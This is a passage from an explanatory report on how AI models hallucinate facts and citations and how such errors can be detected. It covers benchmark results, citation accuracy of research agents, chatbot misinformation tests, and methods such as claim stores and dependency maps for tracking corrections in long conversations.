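2. It opens the most promising results in full, typically up to two web pages and one PDF per round.
3. It selects the most relevant parts, up to about 1,500 words in total.
4. It decides whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim. If it can't decide, it hands the claim to a model that can run its own searches.

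Because of the third step, the judge can use any part of a document but does not process the whole document at once. It is still more thorough than SAFE, which uses only the snippets that a search engine returns and may reject a true claim because the supporting sentence is elsewhere in the document.

Under the instructions for legal claims, a reference fails if it has the wrong year or page number, and a claim fails if the source only partly supports it. A hallucination rate of 80% therefore includes some true claims with faulty citations.

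Programming replies rarely cite sources, so the judge assesses each reply as a whole. A reply counts as hallucinated if it tries to install or import something that doesn't exist, or if it calls an invented function.

Two postgraduate students tested the judge by checking about 120 claims from 10 replies to research questions, which took around 10 hours. They agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content verdicts.

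| Judge | Agreement with the students on references | Agreement on content |
|---|---|---|
| HalluHard's judge | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

On 120 claims, HalluHard's judge beat SAFE by about seven claims and the OpenAI model by about four, so a larger sample could easily change the ranking. The judge cost only about a third as much as the OpenAI model, however. If all its disagreements with the students were in the same direction, a measured rate for research questions could be off by about 12 points.

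### What web search changed

Without search, average hallucination rates ranged from 53.8% for GPT-5.2 with thinking (its reasoning mode) to 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, OpenAI's smallest model in the test. Larger and newer models generally hallucinated less than smaller and older ones from the same company. Fan and colleagues tested two models both with and without search.

| Domain | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with thinking | GPT-5.2 with thinking and search |
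|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The average combines rates for single claims with rates for whole programming replies. In the three citation domains alone, search lowered Opus's rate from 71.5% to 30.6% and GPT-5.2's from 60.9% to 45.7%.

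With search, Opus's error rate rose slightly in programming, and GPT-5.2's rose slightly in law. Both increases are small enough to be chance, but neither result shows any sign that search helped. About two thirds of Opus's increase came from Elixir, the least widely known of the four programming languages, where its error rate rose from 23.3% to 32.0%.

These results look poor compared with those on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where GPT-5 with thinking and search answers 95.1% correctly. A short question needs only one answer, while a cited paragraph makes many claims that must each match the source cited for it.

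HalluHard required every model to cite sources in every run, so it can't show whether the requirement reduced false claims or increased them. It does show that requiring citations is a weak safeguard on its own. Without search, more than a quarter of GPT-5.2's references on research questions failed, as did well over a third of Opus's.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

The research questions also show which kind of citation failure search fixes. A claim counts as hallucinated if either its reference or its content fails. The last column below subtracts reference failures from all hallucinated claims, leaving the share of claims whose reference is correct but whose source doesn't support them.

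| Model | Reference failure | Content failure | Either | Correct reference, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking and search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% | 22.6% |

Search removed most reference failures for both models. But GPT-5.2 still cited real sources that didn't support its claims for about the same share of claims as without search. Nearly all of its improvement came from citing fewer nonexistent papers and making fewer errors in the details of real ones.

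Fan and colleagues think the cause is what the models can read. Paper titles appear widely on the web, but the details of a paper usually appear only in its full text, so a model can remember a title correctly and still guess at the findings. Search doesn't necessarily solve this, because many papers are PDFs and the models could not open PDFs directly from the links they found. Opus cited encyclopedias more often, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, so some of Opus's advantage may come from choosing sources that are easier to read. That doesn't help much when someone needs the original study.

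More thinking did not reliably help either. In the legal domain, GPT-5.2's rate without search was 46.4% with no thinking, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with the most. Opus cited more sources without supporting its claims better. The number of different sources it cited rose from 734 to 1,073, while its rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting.

In a separate test of 350 short questions, models abstained more often when the paper or artwork in the question was invented than when it was real but obscure. The researchers suggest that the few traces an obscure item leaves in the training text are enough to encourage a guess.

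### Do citations get worse as the conversation goes on?

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose over the three turns. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, and they counted how many incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. On research questions without search, the share that reappeared ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek's reasoning model to 20.5% (34 of 166) for GPT-5.2 without thinking. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256.

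Repetition on this scale probably explains only part of the rise, particularly for Opus. The follow-up questions may explain some of it, since the simulated user had instructions to ask something specific, and specific questions call for details on which the models are less reliable. The test doesn't separate the two explanations. Li and colleagues' experiment also suggests caution, because erasing a model's earlier replies recovered only about a seventh of what it had lost in split conversations.

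In programming, the trend was the opposite. Those conversations began with a broad request to build something and narrowed to fixing one function or handling one unusual case, which gave the model less room to invent packages. Later turns are therefore not inherently worse.

Three turns is also much shorter than a real collaboration. A wrong reference that remains for 50 turns may end up in the draft, the summary and the bibliography, where each copy makes the others look more reliable. Deleting a bad reference from the working file as soon as someone finds it, and noting why, takes little effort.

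### How accurate are research agents?

A research agent searches the web many times for one question and writes a report with citations. In May 2026, Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models as research agents on 130 questions. A program split each report into sentences and paired them with their citations. The system then fetched every cited page and checked whether the link worked, whether the page was about the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supported the sentence's facts. A language model made the last two checks, and the researchers calibrated its factual verdicts by reviewing 50 to 100 of them by hand.

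| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

As in HalluHard, the links work and the pages are relevant, but many of the claims go beyond what the page says. The two studies also agree fairly well on individual models, despite using different questions and a different judge. On HalluHard's research questions, with search, the sources supported about 70% of Opus 4.5's claims and about 48% of GPT-5.2's. Newer models were not consistently better, since GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 scored below Opus 4.5.

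More searching made the citations less accurate. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150. The share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. More than half of GPT-5.4's drop came as the limit rose from 2 to 10 calls. The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model with more passages in its input more easily attaches a fact to the wrong source or merges facts from several.

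Part of the fall could come from the scoring. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence in the passage that had no citation of its own, though the writer may have meant it only for the last sentence. If longer searches lead to longer passages between citations, this rule would produce more apparent failures even if the model used its sources just as accurately. The rule can't easily explain why GPT-5.4 fell so much further than Opus 4.6, unless their reports also differ in layout.

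Other measurements are more favorable. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites results from DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks, where citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from the same benchmark and got 39% to 77% for the leading companies' models. The systems differed, but so did the rules for pairing sentences with citations and judging support, and the rules could account for much of the gap. On DRACO, a set of 100 tasks taken from real use of the search company Perplexity's product, the best system reached 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy.

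For the clinic report, the search results suggest giving the model a few documents at a time. An agent could look up the patient count in one session and the neighbouring clinic's costs in another, and save a quotation with each figure.

### What a correct citation doesn't show

A citation can be correct even if the model never used the source. Suppose the model takes the figure of 4,500 from an earlier turn and then cites the leaflet, which gives the same number. The citation would pass every check described so far because the leaflet supports the claim, even though the model would have written 4,500 without it.

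Fan and colleagues treat a retrievable source with a matching passage as evidence that the model used that document. This is a reasonable assumption for a benchmark, but a match doesn't prove it. The same fact may appear in hundreds of places in the training text, and the model may have learned the fact from one page and the paper's title from another. The problem is clearest when citations are added after writing, because the claim was made before anyone looked for a source.

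One way to test whether a model relies on a document is to change the document:

1. Give the model the leaflet in a new session and ask for the patient count.
2. Change 4,500 to 4,700 in a copy of the leaflet.
3. Ask again in another new session, with only the altered copy.

If the answer is still 4,500, the model took the figure from somewhere else. If it becomes 4,700, the leaflet affected the answer, at least in that run. Repeating the test several times helps rule out chance differences between answers.

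For a finished report, how the model got the figure often doesn't matter, because a reader can open the leaflet and check whether it supports the figure. It matters more while the work is still changing. If the clinic publishes a new leaflet that says 5,000, a model that relied on the old one should update its figure when it receives the new text, but a model that took the figure from the conversation may keep writing 4,500 and cite the new leaflet for it. Someone therefore has to repeat the support check after every change to a source, even for claims that passed before.

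If a model starts with a claim and then finds three pages that agree, they do not make the claim three times as certain. The model may have left out pages that disagreed, or all three may have copied the claim from one source.

### When the source is wrong, old or missing

A support check assumes that the source is correct, so a claim based on an outdated source can pass. *Fake (AI) News*, a blog post about a 2025 study of AI assistants by public broadcasters, describes an assistant that answered a question about bird flu by saying that a vaccine trial was currently under way in Oxford. Its source was a BBC article nearly 20 years old. The post also reports that, shortly after Leo's election, Microsoft's Copilot named Francis as the Pope and mentioned in the same reply that he was dead. A verifier could catch the first error by comparing "currently" with the date of the article, and the second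 without any source, because the reply contradicts itself.

DW, the German broadcaster and one of the 22 organizations that took part in the study, reports that four widely used assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time. That figure includes problems with sourcing and context as well as accuracy, so it is not a rate of false claims.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found similar problems in 2026. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes gave outdated figures or policies as current, and several presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Citing an official source would not prevent the second error unless the answer also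 kept to the source's limits, because an English page can be correct and current without covering Scotland.

Sometimes no good source exists yet. From February 2026, Full Fact asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about circulating false claims just before it published its own articles on them, and again afterwards. In the first five months it recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and 6 after. Most involved pictures or videos, such as an AI-generated image of a damaged Ryanair cabin window that ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro all called real.

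In the second round of questions, a reliable source helped models correct some mistakes but not others. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected itself once the fact check was online. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro kept describing a fake image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II space mission, as real, while Grok and another Gemini model used Full Fact's article to correct the same mistake. Grok also withdrew a false quotation it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly said he wasn't the mayor.

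In another case, a Gemini model correctly answered that there were no reports of Prince William challenging the mayor of London, then added that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs. For this claim, it linked to fake news articles of the kind that Full Fact regularly debunks. The answer would have passed a rule requiring a source for every claim, and it might also have passed a check that the sources support the claims.

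An error rate can't be calculated from these figures because Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked. It also chose claims that were already misleading people, which makes the test harder than ordinary use. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and that its consumer website consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos. Both objections are fair, but many business tools reach models through a developer channel and may well run on older versions too.

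Chatbots did better in an August 2026 test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Timing may partly explain the contrast with Full Fact's results, because a chatbot can usually find some debunking of an established propaganda story but not of a picture posted an hour ago.

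Web access can also expose a model to more bad sources. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that NewsGuard found chatbots were spreading false information at twice the rate of August 2024. Over the same period, companies had given the chatbots web access and made them decline fewer questions. Either change could have raised the rate, so the finding doesn't show that web access caused the increase.

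A user can address some of this by ranking sources in advance. For the clinic, the patient register should override the leaflet, and a newer leaflet should override an older one. Each saved source needs a date, a publisher and a note of what it covers, so that a verifier can reject the old leaflet even though it supports the claim. If the only source is a page of unknown origin, the claim should stay "not verified", with the link kept for later checking.

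## How can a reply be checked against the earlier conversation?

A source check can pass a claim that the user has already corrected. Suppose the figure of 4,000 patients came from the clinic's last annual report, and at turn 60 the user tells the model that the patient register shows 5,000. If the model writes 4,000 again at turn 90 and cites the annual report, the link works, the page is relevant and the number is there. The source check misses the error because the correction is only in the conversation.

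Ranking the register above the annual report helps only if the verifier has the register. Many decisions made in a conversation, such as leaving the neighbouring clinic out of the summary, do not appear in any document. A verifier for a long collaboration therefore needs the earlier conversation in some form. It can read the whole history, search it, read a summary of it, or use a separate record of the claims made in it.

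### Four ways to supply the conversation

The whole history omits nothing, but it contains both 4,000 and 5,000, so the model has to work out which figure is current. In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) tested models on 78 questions about facts that changed between chat sessions, such as where a friend lives. With the full text, GPT-4.1-mini answered 82% correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 92%. These histories had only about two sessions each, so GPT-5.4 would probably score lower on a long project.

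A summary is shorter but may leave out the fact needed. Patel had the same models keep notes of at most 300 characters, rewrite them after each session, and answer from the notes alone. GPT-5.4's score fell to 77% and GPT-4.1-mini's to 63%. In one case, the user's friend Rachel had moved to the suburbs, but GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about her. Most real summaries are much longer than 300 characters, so Patel also tried a larger limit. With about 48 sessions to summarize, GPT-4.1-mini scored 28% whether it had 300 characters or about 7,150. That test used only 25 questions, too few to rule out a moderate benefit from the larger limit.

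Searching the history tends to return the old and new versions together, because "4,000 patients" and "5,000 patients" match the same query. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested two models on 74 questions for which a later statement had replaced an earlier one. They gave the models four numbered statements per question and told them that higher numbers replace lower ones. When the four were the newest statement and three unrelated ones, both models answered every question correctly. When the four were the newest statement, the old one and two unrelated ones, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 wrong answers, the model gave the old value.

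The facts were invented, which may exaggerate the effect. In one example, the newest statement names Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the old one names the real author, Pierre Beaumarchais. The models may have answered from what they had learned in training, which would not include a clinic's patient count.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) found a similar effect with real facts, such as which team a cyclist rides for. It compared two memory stores that returned the same current statement first for all 468 questions. The first store kept only the current version of each fact, while the second also returned old versions. Without dates, Qwen2.5-14B answered 98.3% of questions correctly with the first store and 32.7% with the second. GLM-4.6, a larger model, scored 97.9% and 68.4%. When every statement included its year, Qwen scored 98.3% with both stores, and the gap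 between GLM's two scores shrank to 1.5 points.

Dating every figure is therefore an easy precaution, but it doesn't identify which conclusions depended on the old figure. A separate record of claims can do this if it includes each claim's status and the reasons for it. Building the record takes extra model calls, and a mistake in it can cause errors in every later check.

### VISTA's store of accepted claims

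Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025), in *VISTA*, describe one such record. The 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics accepted the paper. VISTA goes through a conversation in order and processes each of the assistant's turns in four steps:

1. A model splits the turn into claims, using the earlier conversation to fill in names and pronouns. It also extracts what the turn takes for granted. "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" gives one claim about embroidery and another about the assistant.
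2. The model compares each claim with the reference text for that turn and with the store of claims accepted so far, then labels it verified or unverifiable.
3. It sorts the unverifiable claims into four kinds.
4. It adds some of the claims to the store.

| Label | Example from the clinic | Enters the store? |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | "The clinic costs €600,000 a year", which the budget confirms | yes |
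| Out of scope (opinion or personal experience) | "The waiting room feels cramped" | yes |
| Contradicted | "The clinic has 3,000 patients", when the register gives 5,000 | no |
| Lacking evidence | "The neighbouring clinic opened in 1998", when no source mentions it | no |
| Abstention | "I don't know how many nurses work there" | no |

VISTA stores opinions because a later turn may contradict them. It also labels abstentions separately, which avoids FActScore's fault of counting "I don't know" as an unsupported claim.

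Lewis and colleagues tested eight models on four sets of conversations in which each reply should follow some supplied evidence. The task was to decide whether a turn contained anything unverifiable. They compared VISTA with FActScore and with direct judging, in which a model assesses the whole turn at once. These are the accuracy figures for GPT-5, a 2025 model:

| Dataset | VISTA | FActScore | Direct judging |
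|---|---|---|---|
| AIS | 60.2% | 59.2% | 57.4% |
| BEGIN | 87.2% | 71.0% | 70.0% |
| FaithDial | 79.5% | 67.0% | 64.7% |
| FADE | 63.4% | 59.9% | 59.5% |

VISTA beat FActScore in all 32 combinations of model and dataset, and it beat direct judging in 30 of them. Its gains were often larger with small open models.

The datasets' labels may explain some of the low scores. Three linguistics students labelled 888 claims from 227 turns and disagreed with the existing labels on 26.4% of the turns. In 52 of those turns, the students found something unverifiable although the dataset had marked the turn as fine. Of these 52, 34 contained unsupported or contradicted claims and 18 contained only subjective or uncertain ones, so part of the disagreement is about whether an opinion should count against a turn.

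VISTA with GPT-5 matched the students' labels on 92.5% of turns, but always answering "unverifiable" would have matched 83.3%. The test also probably favours VISTA, because the students used its five labels and judged claims that a model had extracted for them.

The store of accepted claims made almost no difference in the main test, on FaithDial, because most replies drew on the document supplied for that turn. VISTA with DeepSeek-V3 scored 81.70% with the store and 81.74% without it. Lewis and colleagues therefore ran a second test on 500 dialogues. In half of them, one speaker contradicts an earlier turn. The table shows the share of these contradictions that each of two models found.

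| What the verifier received | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| The store of claims | 15.2% | 21.2% |
| The dialogue history | 85.6% | 33.6% |
| Both | 86.4% | 61.2% |
| The whole dialogue, judged directly | 86.8% | 52.0% |

The store alone worked badly because a claim loses its context when a model extracts it. In one example, one extracted claim places the assistant's brother outside the town and another places him in the city. Alone, the claims could describe two brothers, but the dialogue makes clear there is only one. Providing the history solved this problem for GPT-5, and adding the store then improved its results very little. DeepSeek-V3, however, found nearly twice as many contradictions with both. A strong model may not need a record of claims for a conversation it can easily read in full, though these dialogues can't show whether that holds for a project of several hundred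 turns.

### When a false claim enters the store

VISTA uses accepted claims as evidence for later ones and has no step for withdrawing them, so accepting a false claim can lead it to reject the correction. If the annual report supports 4,000 patients, VISTA stores that figure. It does not store the user's message about the register, because it extracts claims only from the assistant's turns. When the model later writes the true figure, 5,000, the claim conflicts with the store. Unless the register is the reference text for that turn, VISTA may label 5,000 "contradicted" and leave it out, and the next mention of 4,000 will pass.

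Even a good verifier will accept some false claims. At the rates in the earlier worked example, about 20 false claims would enter the store for every 1,000 checked, and each could then support further claims.

If a system stores the assistant's opinions alongside verified facts, it may label a later claim "verified" only because the assistant expressed the same opinion earlier, even if no document supports it. If the system also saved its reason for accepting each claim, a user who learned that an annual report was wrong could find every claim that relied on it.

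Another safeguard is to keep speculation out of an assistant's memory, and *AgentMemGate* (2026) tests a gate that does this. The gate raised task accuracy by 9.5 points with GPT-5.5 and 8.3 with Claude Opus 4.8 in the version that extracts claims more cautiously. Some speculation still got through. In a variant that added a retry, contamination from confidently stated plans was 15.0% with GPT-5.5 and 28.3% with Claude.

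### Linking conclusions to their reasons

A plain list of claims doesn't connect the 4,000 patients to "costlier than the neighbour". *Temporal Graph Network* (Rathore, Aneesh and Singh, 2026) adds connections by representing a conversation as a graph. Each turn is a point, and lines connect consecutive turns and turns that mention the same person, place or thing. A small neural network passes information along these lines and predicts whether the conversation contains a hallucination.

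The network was right about 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an earlier graph method. But the earlier method's scores are almost exactly what a program would get by flagging every conversation if 43% of them contained a hallucination. If so, a program that flagged none would be right 57% of the time, so 61% is a small improvement. The network recognized only 2% of the incoherent conversations. Also, two turns can mention the same clinic without either being a reason for the other.

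He and colleagues instead link each claim to the earlier claims that support it. In their system, published in May 2026 and since revised, a language model called the Interpreter translates every message into one or more of eight operations. A program then applies the operations to a dependency map, which stores each claim with an identifier, a status (active, weakened, abandoned or resolved) and a list of supporting claims. Active and resolved claims count as still standing.

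| Operation | Effect on the map | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Adds an active claim | "The clinic has 4,000 patients." |
| Hypothesize | Adds a conclusion and links it to its supporting claims | "So it costs more per patient than its neighbour." |
| Support | Links new evidence to an existing claim | "The auditor also found it expensive." |
| Undermine | Records evidence against a claim and marks it weakened | "That count may leave out children." |
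| Revise | Marks a claim abandoned | "The count was wrong." |
| Expand awareness | Adds an idea that was missing from the discussion | "We could count visits instead." |
| Resolve | Marks a claim resolved and records any dissent | "Agreed, we'll use cost per patient." |
| Question | Logs an open question | "Why is the neighbour cheaper?" |

To check a new statement, the program finds the matching record and traces its supporting claims, the claims that support those, and so on. The statement passes only if every claim along the way still stands. Let Dep*(*c*) be the set containing claim *c* and every claim it depends on, directly or indirectly, and let *S* be the set of claims that still stand. The statement is grounded if Dep*(*c*) ⊆ *S*.

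When someone withdraws a claim, the program follows the links backward to collect the claims that rest directly on it, then the claims that rest on those, until it finds no more. He et al. call the collected claims the affected set.

### The clinic's correction, step by step

Suppose the map contains seven records when the user reports the correct patient count.

| Record | Claim | Rests on | After the correction |
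|---|---|---|---|
| A | The clinic costs €600,000 a year | – | stands |
| B | It has 4,000 patients | – | withdrawn |
| C | It costs €150 per patient | A, B | loses support |
| D | The neighbour costs €130 per patient | – | stands |
| E | The clinic is costlier than its neighbour | C, D | loses support |
| F | The clinic's budget should be cut | E | loses support |
| G | The clinic costs €50,000 a month | A | stands |

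The Interpreter should translate the correction into a Revise operation, which marks B abandoned, and an Observe operation, which adds a new record H for the 5,000 patients. The program then finds C in the first round, E in the second and F in the third. Recalculating the report's figures would miss F, which is a recommendation. If the model later writes "costlier than its neighbour", the check goes from E to C to B and fails.

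The program reports the affected claims but doesn't rewrite them. The model still has to calculate €120 per patient and write that the clinic is cheaper, and the Interpreter has to record both claims with links to H. Until then, the new conclusion also fails the check, because it has no record.

A claim that loses support may still be true, since there may be other reasons to cut the budget. The map's rule is crude because a claim fails if any one of its recorded supports fails, even if the others would be enough. Recording a second reason for the budget cut therefore makes F easier to overturn, so an affected claim should prompt a review rather than automatic deletion.

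The method can track decisions as well as facts. In an example from He and colleagues, a team chooses Yjs, a software library for shared editing, on three assumptions: documents are short, people edit them in bursts, and nobody has confirmed a plan for long-running documents. When the company confirms that plan, the affected set contains only the decision to use Yjs. The team's earlier decision not to write its own system still stands because it was based on a six-week deadline.

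### How much does the map help?

In the main test, models answer questions about current values from long streams of numbered facts, 35% to 40% of which are replaced by later facts. For this test, He and colleagues built the map with hand-written rules instead of a language model. Across five models from 2024 and 2025, accuracy on questions that need only one fact was 0.46–0.95 with ordinary retrieval and 0.94–0.98 with the map. Weak models gained most. Accuracy rose from 0.463 to 0.975 for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 0.950 to 0.978 for GPT-4o.

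A control experiment shows where the gain came from. These are the scores for GPT-4o-mini:

| Facts given to the model | Questions needing one fact | Questions needing several |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved from all facts | 0.708 | 0.065 |
| Retrieved from current facts only | 0.980 | 0.228 |
| Found by following links between current facts | 0.970 | 0.715 |

For questions that need only one fact, the whole gain comes from removing facts that have since been replaced. Following links matters when the model has to combine several facts. But those links connect facts about the same people and places, so this benchmark hardly tests whether the map can be used to find the conclusions that depended on a retracted claim.

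ReviseQA comes closer, because it tests whether a model can tell if a conclusion still follows after each of seven changes to the premises. GPT-4o got all seven answers right in 16.1% of 930 scenarios when it read the text, 24.2% with retrieval and 34.8% with the map. The map helped considerably, but the model still got at least one answer wrong in most scenarios.

He and colleagues also tested the tracing step alone, using 64 scenarios in which the correct links were already available. The program found the exact affected set every time, while a search that stopped after one step did so in only 13. GPT-4o got all 64 right when given just the relevant chain of steps, and 61 when given the full case file of about 51,000 tokens. Tracing a retraction seems fairly easy once the links exist, but writing the links down correctly is harder.

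The map keeps prompts short. On the stream of facts, the model received an average of 97 to 174 tokens per question, compared with 753 to 811 for retrieval and 6,000 to 114,500 for the full text. Building the map with a language model offsets some of this saving. GPT-4o needed 96,600 tokens to process a 6,000-token stream, so it would take about 16 questions for the map to use fewer tokens overall than sending the full text each time.

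The advantage was much smaller in open conversation. On BEAM, a set of 20 long conversations, GPT-4o built the map from the raw text. When the evidence for a question included something that was later revised in the conversation, the average score was 0.249 with the map and 0.202 with retrieval. When none of the evidence had been revised, the scores were 0.347 and 0.353, so the map gave no benefit. The map may not be worth building for a collaboration with few corrections.

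### What the proofs guarantee

He and colleagues prove several properties of the map. The check accepts a statement exactly when every record in its chain of support still stands. The affected set contains exactly the records with a chain of links to the withdrawn one, and removing them leaves all other records in place. If each operation meets its stated conditions, no standing claim is the target of a recorded objection. In the worst case, both searches take time proportional to the number of records and links.

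The proofs don't show that the claims are true or that the map matches the conversation. They assume that the Interpreter has chosen the right operations, recorded every link and matched the new sentence to the right record. If it records the €150 without a link to the patient count, the program will report that withdrawing the count affects nothing, which is true of the map but not of the conversation.

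The guarantee about objections also covers only those the Interpreter recorded. Under the system's general rules, an explicit correction triggers Revise, but a new value mentioned in passing counts as another observation. If the user writes "With 5,000 patients, how many nurses do we need?", the map may keep both the old and new patient counts active, and "costlier than its neighbour" will still pass the check.

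The Interpreter's accuracy depends heavily on how clearly people state a change. On ReviseQA, where every edit is explicit, GPT-4o recorded 4,355 of the 4,361 required removals. In a scripted conversation among three engineers, GPT-4o chose exactly the right operations for 52% of turns and Claude Sonnet 4 for 63%. On the four most important turns, such as the one where an engineer drops a hypothesis, GPT-4o scored 50% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 30%. The script has only 13 turns, and newer models may do considerably better.

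The Interpreter may also mark statements as replaced when they are still true. On BEAM, it marked 18,696 of the 53,222 statements it extracted as replaced. That is more than a third, which seems high for ordinary conversation.

### Changes that nobody announces

People often reveal a change without mentioning the fact it replaces. For example, a user might say that they cycle to work every day and, months later, that they have broken a leg. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) includes 400 such cases in chat histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of them, the new message concerns the same fact as the old one, as when a user who has said which city they live in later mentions setting up utilities in a different city. In the rest, the new message concerns a different fact that affects the old one, as with the broken leg.

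Each case has three questions. One asks whether the old fact still holds, another assumes it does, and the third is an ordinary request that depends on it, such as a plan for the week's commute.

| System and type of change | Direct question | Question that assumes the old fact | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, same fact | 92% | 30% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, knock-on effect | 69% | 14% | 55% |
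| GPT-5.4, same fact | 35% | 2% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4, knock-on effect | 9% | 2% | 17% |
| CUPMem, same fact | 91% | 78% | 32% |
| CUPMem, knock-on effect | 89% | 75% | 43% |

Gemini had the highest overall score among the models that read the whole history, at 55.2%. Its low scores in the middle column matter for collaborations because users often build assumptions into requests, as in "Since our clinic costs more than its neighbour, draft a section on savings." The models date from early 2026 or before.

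Most ready-made memory systems did no better than the underlying model alone. GPT-4o-mini scored 8.7% when it read the history directly, with some irrelevant sessions removed so that the history would fit. It scored 8.3% with the memory system Mem0 and 17.8% with LightMem, the best of the five. For the first two kinds of question, LightMem retrieved the new evidence 77.5% of the time, so retrieval was not the main problem. When new evidence arrived, LightMem often found the old entry too, but it flagged only 3.3% of those entries for an update.

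CUPMem, a prototype by the same researchers, makes that decision when each message arrives. It looks for old entries that the message could affect, including those on related subjects, and marks each one as current, stale, replaced or unknown. It then answers only from current entries. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score to 68.0%. The researchers designed both the test and the system, which may have helped the score. CUPMem still did worse than Gemini on ordinary requests.

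Memory systems can also record a change correctly and then fail to use it. Murshed tested several on 150 changed facts. Graphiti recorded 157 of 179 replacements, but its default search ignored those records and returned the current fact first only 34.7% of the time. Ranking the facts it had marked as valid above the others raised this to 83.3%. A later release of Mem0 no longer had the step that decides whether a new statement replaces an old one. Any update can change these details, so a team that relies on such a system should periodically correct a test fact and check which version the system returns.

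Deleting old facts is riskier than marking them as withdrawn. ERASE, a method that edits related entries whenever a new statement arrives, did well with GLM-4.6. With the smaller Qwen2.5-14B, it also deleted facts unrelated to the new statement, and for 13.3% of the facts tested, its search results contained no version of the fact. *DyadMem* (2026) found the same weakness across 20 models. Even when the models started from correct memories, an average of 84.1% of the deletions that open models proposed were wrong, compared with 78.1% for commercial models. If a system marks the entry about the 4,000 patients as withdrawn instead of deleting it, a person can still restore it if the correction turns out to be wrong.

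## How are long pieces of work checked and repaired?

Even if every reply agrees with the conversation and its sources, the finished report can omit a section the user asked for, or use a figure from a draft budget when the final one was on file. Long work therefore needs to be checked as a whole before delivery. It also needs a way to recover if the user rejects the result, because the mistake may lie many turns back.

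### Ten attempts at one task

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VERIHARNESS*, describe a system that checks finished work without a stronger model or an answer key. The same model does the task and checks it, but the checking happens in separate contexts, meaning fresh sessions that each have their own input:

1. Attempt. The model does the whole task ten times.
2. Resolve disagreements. One context finds the points on which the attempts differ and opens the files that could settle them.
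3. Challenge agreement. Another context takes the points on which all the attempts agree and looks for evidence against them. It also looks for requirements that every attempt missed.
4. Decide. A fresh context reads both sets of findings, picks the best attempt and lists the changes that the evidence supports.
5. Revise. The system makes those changes and delivers the work with a record of each check, its evidence and its verdict. Points that the evidence can't settle stay marked as open.

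The paper's example uses three attempts to find a company's 2025 revenue in its final financial report. Two give 100 million, taken from a draft, and the third gives 120 million, taken from the final report. All three label the figure as US dollars.

A majority vote among the three attempts would give $100 million. The resolver checks the version history and finds that the final report replaced the draft. This supports a figure of 120 million. The challenger checks the source's metadata and finds that the currency is euros. The revised report therefore gives €120 million. None of the three attempts contained that answer, so choosing among them could not have produced it.

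The researchers measure disagreement with entropy. If a share π(*v*) of the attempts gives the answer *v*, then

*H* = −Σ π(*v*) log π(*v*)

For the amount, the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, so *H* is about 0.64. For the currency, *H* is 0 because all the attempts agree, even though they are all wrong.

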